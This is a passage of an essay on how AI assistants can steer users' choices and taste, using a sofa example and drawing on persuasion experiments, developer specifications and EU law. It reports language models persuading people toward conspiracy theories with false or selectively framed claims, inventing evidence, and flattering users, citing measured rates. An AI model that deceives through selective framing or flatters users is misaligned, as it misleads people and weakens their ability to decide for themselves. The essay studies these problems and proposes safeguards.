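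Without an instruction to be accurate, the standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theory by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for it, and lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The share of its checkable claims for the theories that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent.

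Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to promote the theory, it failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did promote the theory, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect.

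It did this mostly with true statements. It could imply something false by picking suggestive facts, leaving out their context or putting them side by side, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by about 5 points.

The model itself can provide some protection. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88 to 97 per cent. Corrections also worked. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had talked to the standard GPT-4o believed the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

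All of these remedies work only when there is a claim to check. GPT-4o made about 12 checkable claims in a typical conversation about a conspiracy theory, but the reply "Green could work. The grey is a lovely, timeless piece" contains none. A model could fully follow an accuracy instruction and still steer the woman to the grey sofa without making a false statement that anyone could correct afterwards.

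A developer could tell the model to give a reason whenever it describes one option more warmly. If the model said "The grey has a hardwood frame and the green has chipboard", the user could check that and decide she doesn't care. This might work better than telling the model to describe every option with equal warmth, which would mislead her if one sofa was better made. The model could still choose its reasons selectively, as it did with conspiracy theories, so steering would be easier to challenge but still possible.

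### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, centres on five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

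Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that fits the sofa problem quite well. OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which would include praising the green sofa because she would like to hear it. It also criticises one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which would include talking her into the grey sofa for her own good. The model may raise things she has overlooked and help her think, but it may not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has made.

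The Spec also has red lines, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged. OpenAI (2025) committed to them in every use of its models, and one prohibits targeted or large-scale manipulation and undermining human autonomy. OpenAI also committed to being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies to do the same but does not require them to. A furniture shop could therefore build an assistant on OpenAI's model without telling customers what instructions the shop had given it.

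The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec discourages flattery in some ways and encourages it in others. OpenAI has removed most of its detailed rules about style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that style should now depend more on what users like, which for many users includes compliments. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A useful example would have been how warmly to respond to a user's taste in sofas.

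Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character more than rules. It tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it more than is good for them. It lists lecturing people who haven't asked as one way an assistant can be unhelpful. It also counts deliberately creating a false impression through selective framing as deception, even when every statement is true. That comes much closer to covering selective warmth than an instruction to be accurate does. The constitution also says that if Claude would not be comfortable revealing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong, a test that resembles Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle.

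Models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI found that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 for compliance with the Spec, but that score averages many kinds of behaviour and doesn't show how often the models flatter. Anthropic research quoted by Willison found sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. It was less common in the other subjects examined, but in these two, as in matters of taste, there is often no fact to contradict a flattering answer.

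Users do not all get the same protection. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the change applied to the free and cheapest plans, while the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change.

### What the law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to how chatbots steer users. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. It doesn't require them to disclose what the chatbot is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that this duty will do little to limit persuasion in chatbot conversations, although it may still matter where people could mistake the AI for a human.

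Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would like regulators to borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising, which do not cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisers to name their sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how.

Article 5, which bans certain uses of AI outright, has applied since 2 February 2025. One of its bans covers manipulation, and a case has to meet several conditions:

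- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that come from people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

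In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets these bans. Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its seriousness depends on factors such as how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy. They also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it, which matters for models like the one that learned to talk users out of trips.

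Faint praise for a green sofa would almost certainly not cause enough harm to fall under the ban. A shop that told its chatbot to make the green sofa sound dull might be using a manipulative technique, and some customers would choose differently as a result. But a customer who ends up with a decent grey sofa at the same price has not suffered significant harm. Because the ban mentions groups of people, a lawyer might argue that a million small losses add up to a large one, though the wording leaves this unclear.

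The same technique could meet the test on a more serious subject. A chatbot might describe a cheap, safe pension fund flatly and a ruinous one with enthusiasm, or do the same with an effective medicine and a useless supplement. The harm comes from what the person decides, so a regulator cannot judge faint praise by its style alone. A change in taste would be harder to bring under Article 5, because someone who has only grown fond of grey has not yet made a harmful decision.

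European consumer law suits the sofa case better because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm. A business can break it by hiding the commercial purpose of what it tells customers, if this is likely to lead the average customer to buy something they otherwise wouldn't. A shop that is secretly paid by a manufacturer to have its chatbot speak warmly of the manufacturer's products therefore runs a greater legal risk under this older law. Neither law helps the woman much if the chatbot favours grey only because of a quirk in its training, since there is then no hidden purpose and no serious harm.

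### Four ways to answer the sofa user

This leaves most of the choices that affect the woman's taste to the assistant's designer. Suppose she writes that she is leaning towards the green sofa. The designer could adopt any of four policies for the assistant's reply.

| Policy | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Mirror her taste | "The green is gorgeous, and so you. You've always loved rich colours." |
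| Give candid verdicts with reasons | "I'd choose the grey. You said the room gets full sun, and velvet can fade." |
| Give no verdict | "Velvet can fade in full sun. The green has the deeper seat. Which matters more to you?" |
| Give a verdict only when asked | The same as above, with an opinion if she asks for one |

**Mirroring** is easier to defend than its closeness to flattery suggests. The woman is the best authority on what she enjoys, and an assistant loses no accuracy by agreeing with her about colour. If she wants a green room, the most useful assistant may be the one that finds her the best green sofa and shares her pleasure in it.

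But she learns nothing about the green sofa from constant admiration, and it may still lead her to trust the assistant about things she can't judge for herself. An assistant that mirrors her taste can also keep relying on an old or mistaken picture of it. If she once bought a red rug as a present, it may mention her love of rich colours for years. KIberblick reports that, under the new Model Spec, the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should also keep what she has said separate from what it has inferred. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by using her taste to search for sofas without complimenting her on it.

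**Candid verdicts** give a user something to disagree with. If the assistant disapproves of her choice because sunlight would cause fading, she can reply that she has thick curtains. Its praise also becomes worth having because she knows it sometimes disapproves. None of this influence is hidden, so Susser and colleagues' objection to manipulation doesn't apply.

However, people may trust such an assistant less, as they did Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot. Reasons can also be too effective, as they were with the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment. In matters of taste, a model can always find a plausible reason for whatever it favours. If it favours grey with every customer, many living rooms could end up grey, even if each customer was given a reason that sounded sensible.

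**Giving no verdict** avoids this. The woman gets facts and questions, and nobody's approval is at stake. There is a good case for an assistant with over a billion users to have no favourite colour. But it isn't fully neutral, since it chooses which facts to give. People who want a second opinion also don't get one, and some of them will look for one in the wording anyway.

They will find one if the assistant has praised them before. Suppose it complimented her lamp and her rug, and now answers her message about the sofa with a list of facts. Silence is then a signal, and it is possible to work out how strong a signal it is. Say that the assistant compliments 90 per cent of the choices it rates as good and 20 per cent of those it rates as poor, and that she thinks the green sofa is equally likely to be either. When no compliment comes, the chance that the assistant rates the sofa as poor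 is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

She would be right to take the plain list as disapproval, even though the assistant has said nothing against the sofa. If it had never complimented her choices, its silence wouldn't reveal its opinion, because it would be silent about good and poor choices alike. So withholding praise only when a subject seems delicate doesn't work for an assistant that otherwise gushes. An assistant that has already been gushing could at least say why it is stopping, for example, "I'll stick to the facts here, since you're the one who has to like it."

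**Giving a verdict only when asked** keeps most of these advantages and lets her get an opinion if she wants one. By asking, she agrees to some influence. Judging by the diners in the experiment by Dubiel and colleagues, asking permission does more to make the influence fair than to reduce it. People also ask "Isn't it lovely?" when they want reassurance, and an assistant trained on approval will tend to give it.

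The people who most need a warning may never ask for one, so the assistant has to distinguish its opinions from facts the user would obviously want. If a user is considering a green sofa, the assistant should mention unprompted that the manufacturer has recalled it, or that it won't fit through her door, but keep its view of the colour to itself.

For matters of taste, this seems the best default of the four, although no experiment has compared them. It would work better if the assistant asked what she thought before giving its own view. The analysts usually heard the agent's opinion first, and after hearing an opinion it is hard to know what one would have thought alone. The assistant should also not claim a taste it may not have. If she asks whether it likes the green, it can tell her how well the green fits what she has said she wants, and which of its reasons she could sensibly ignore.
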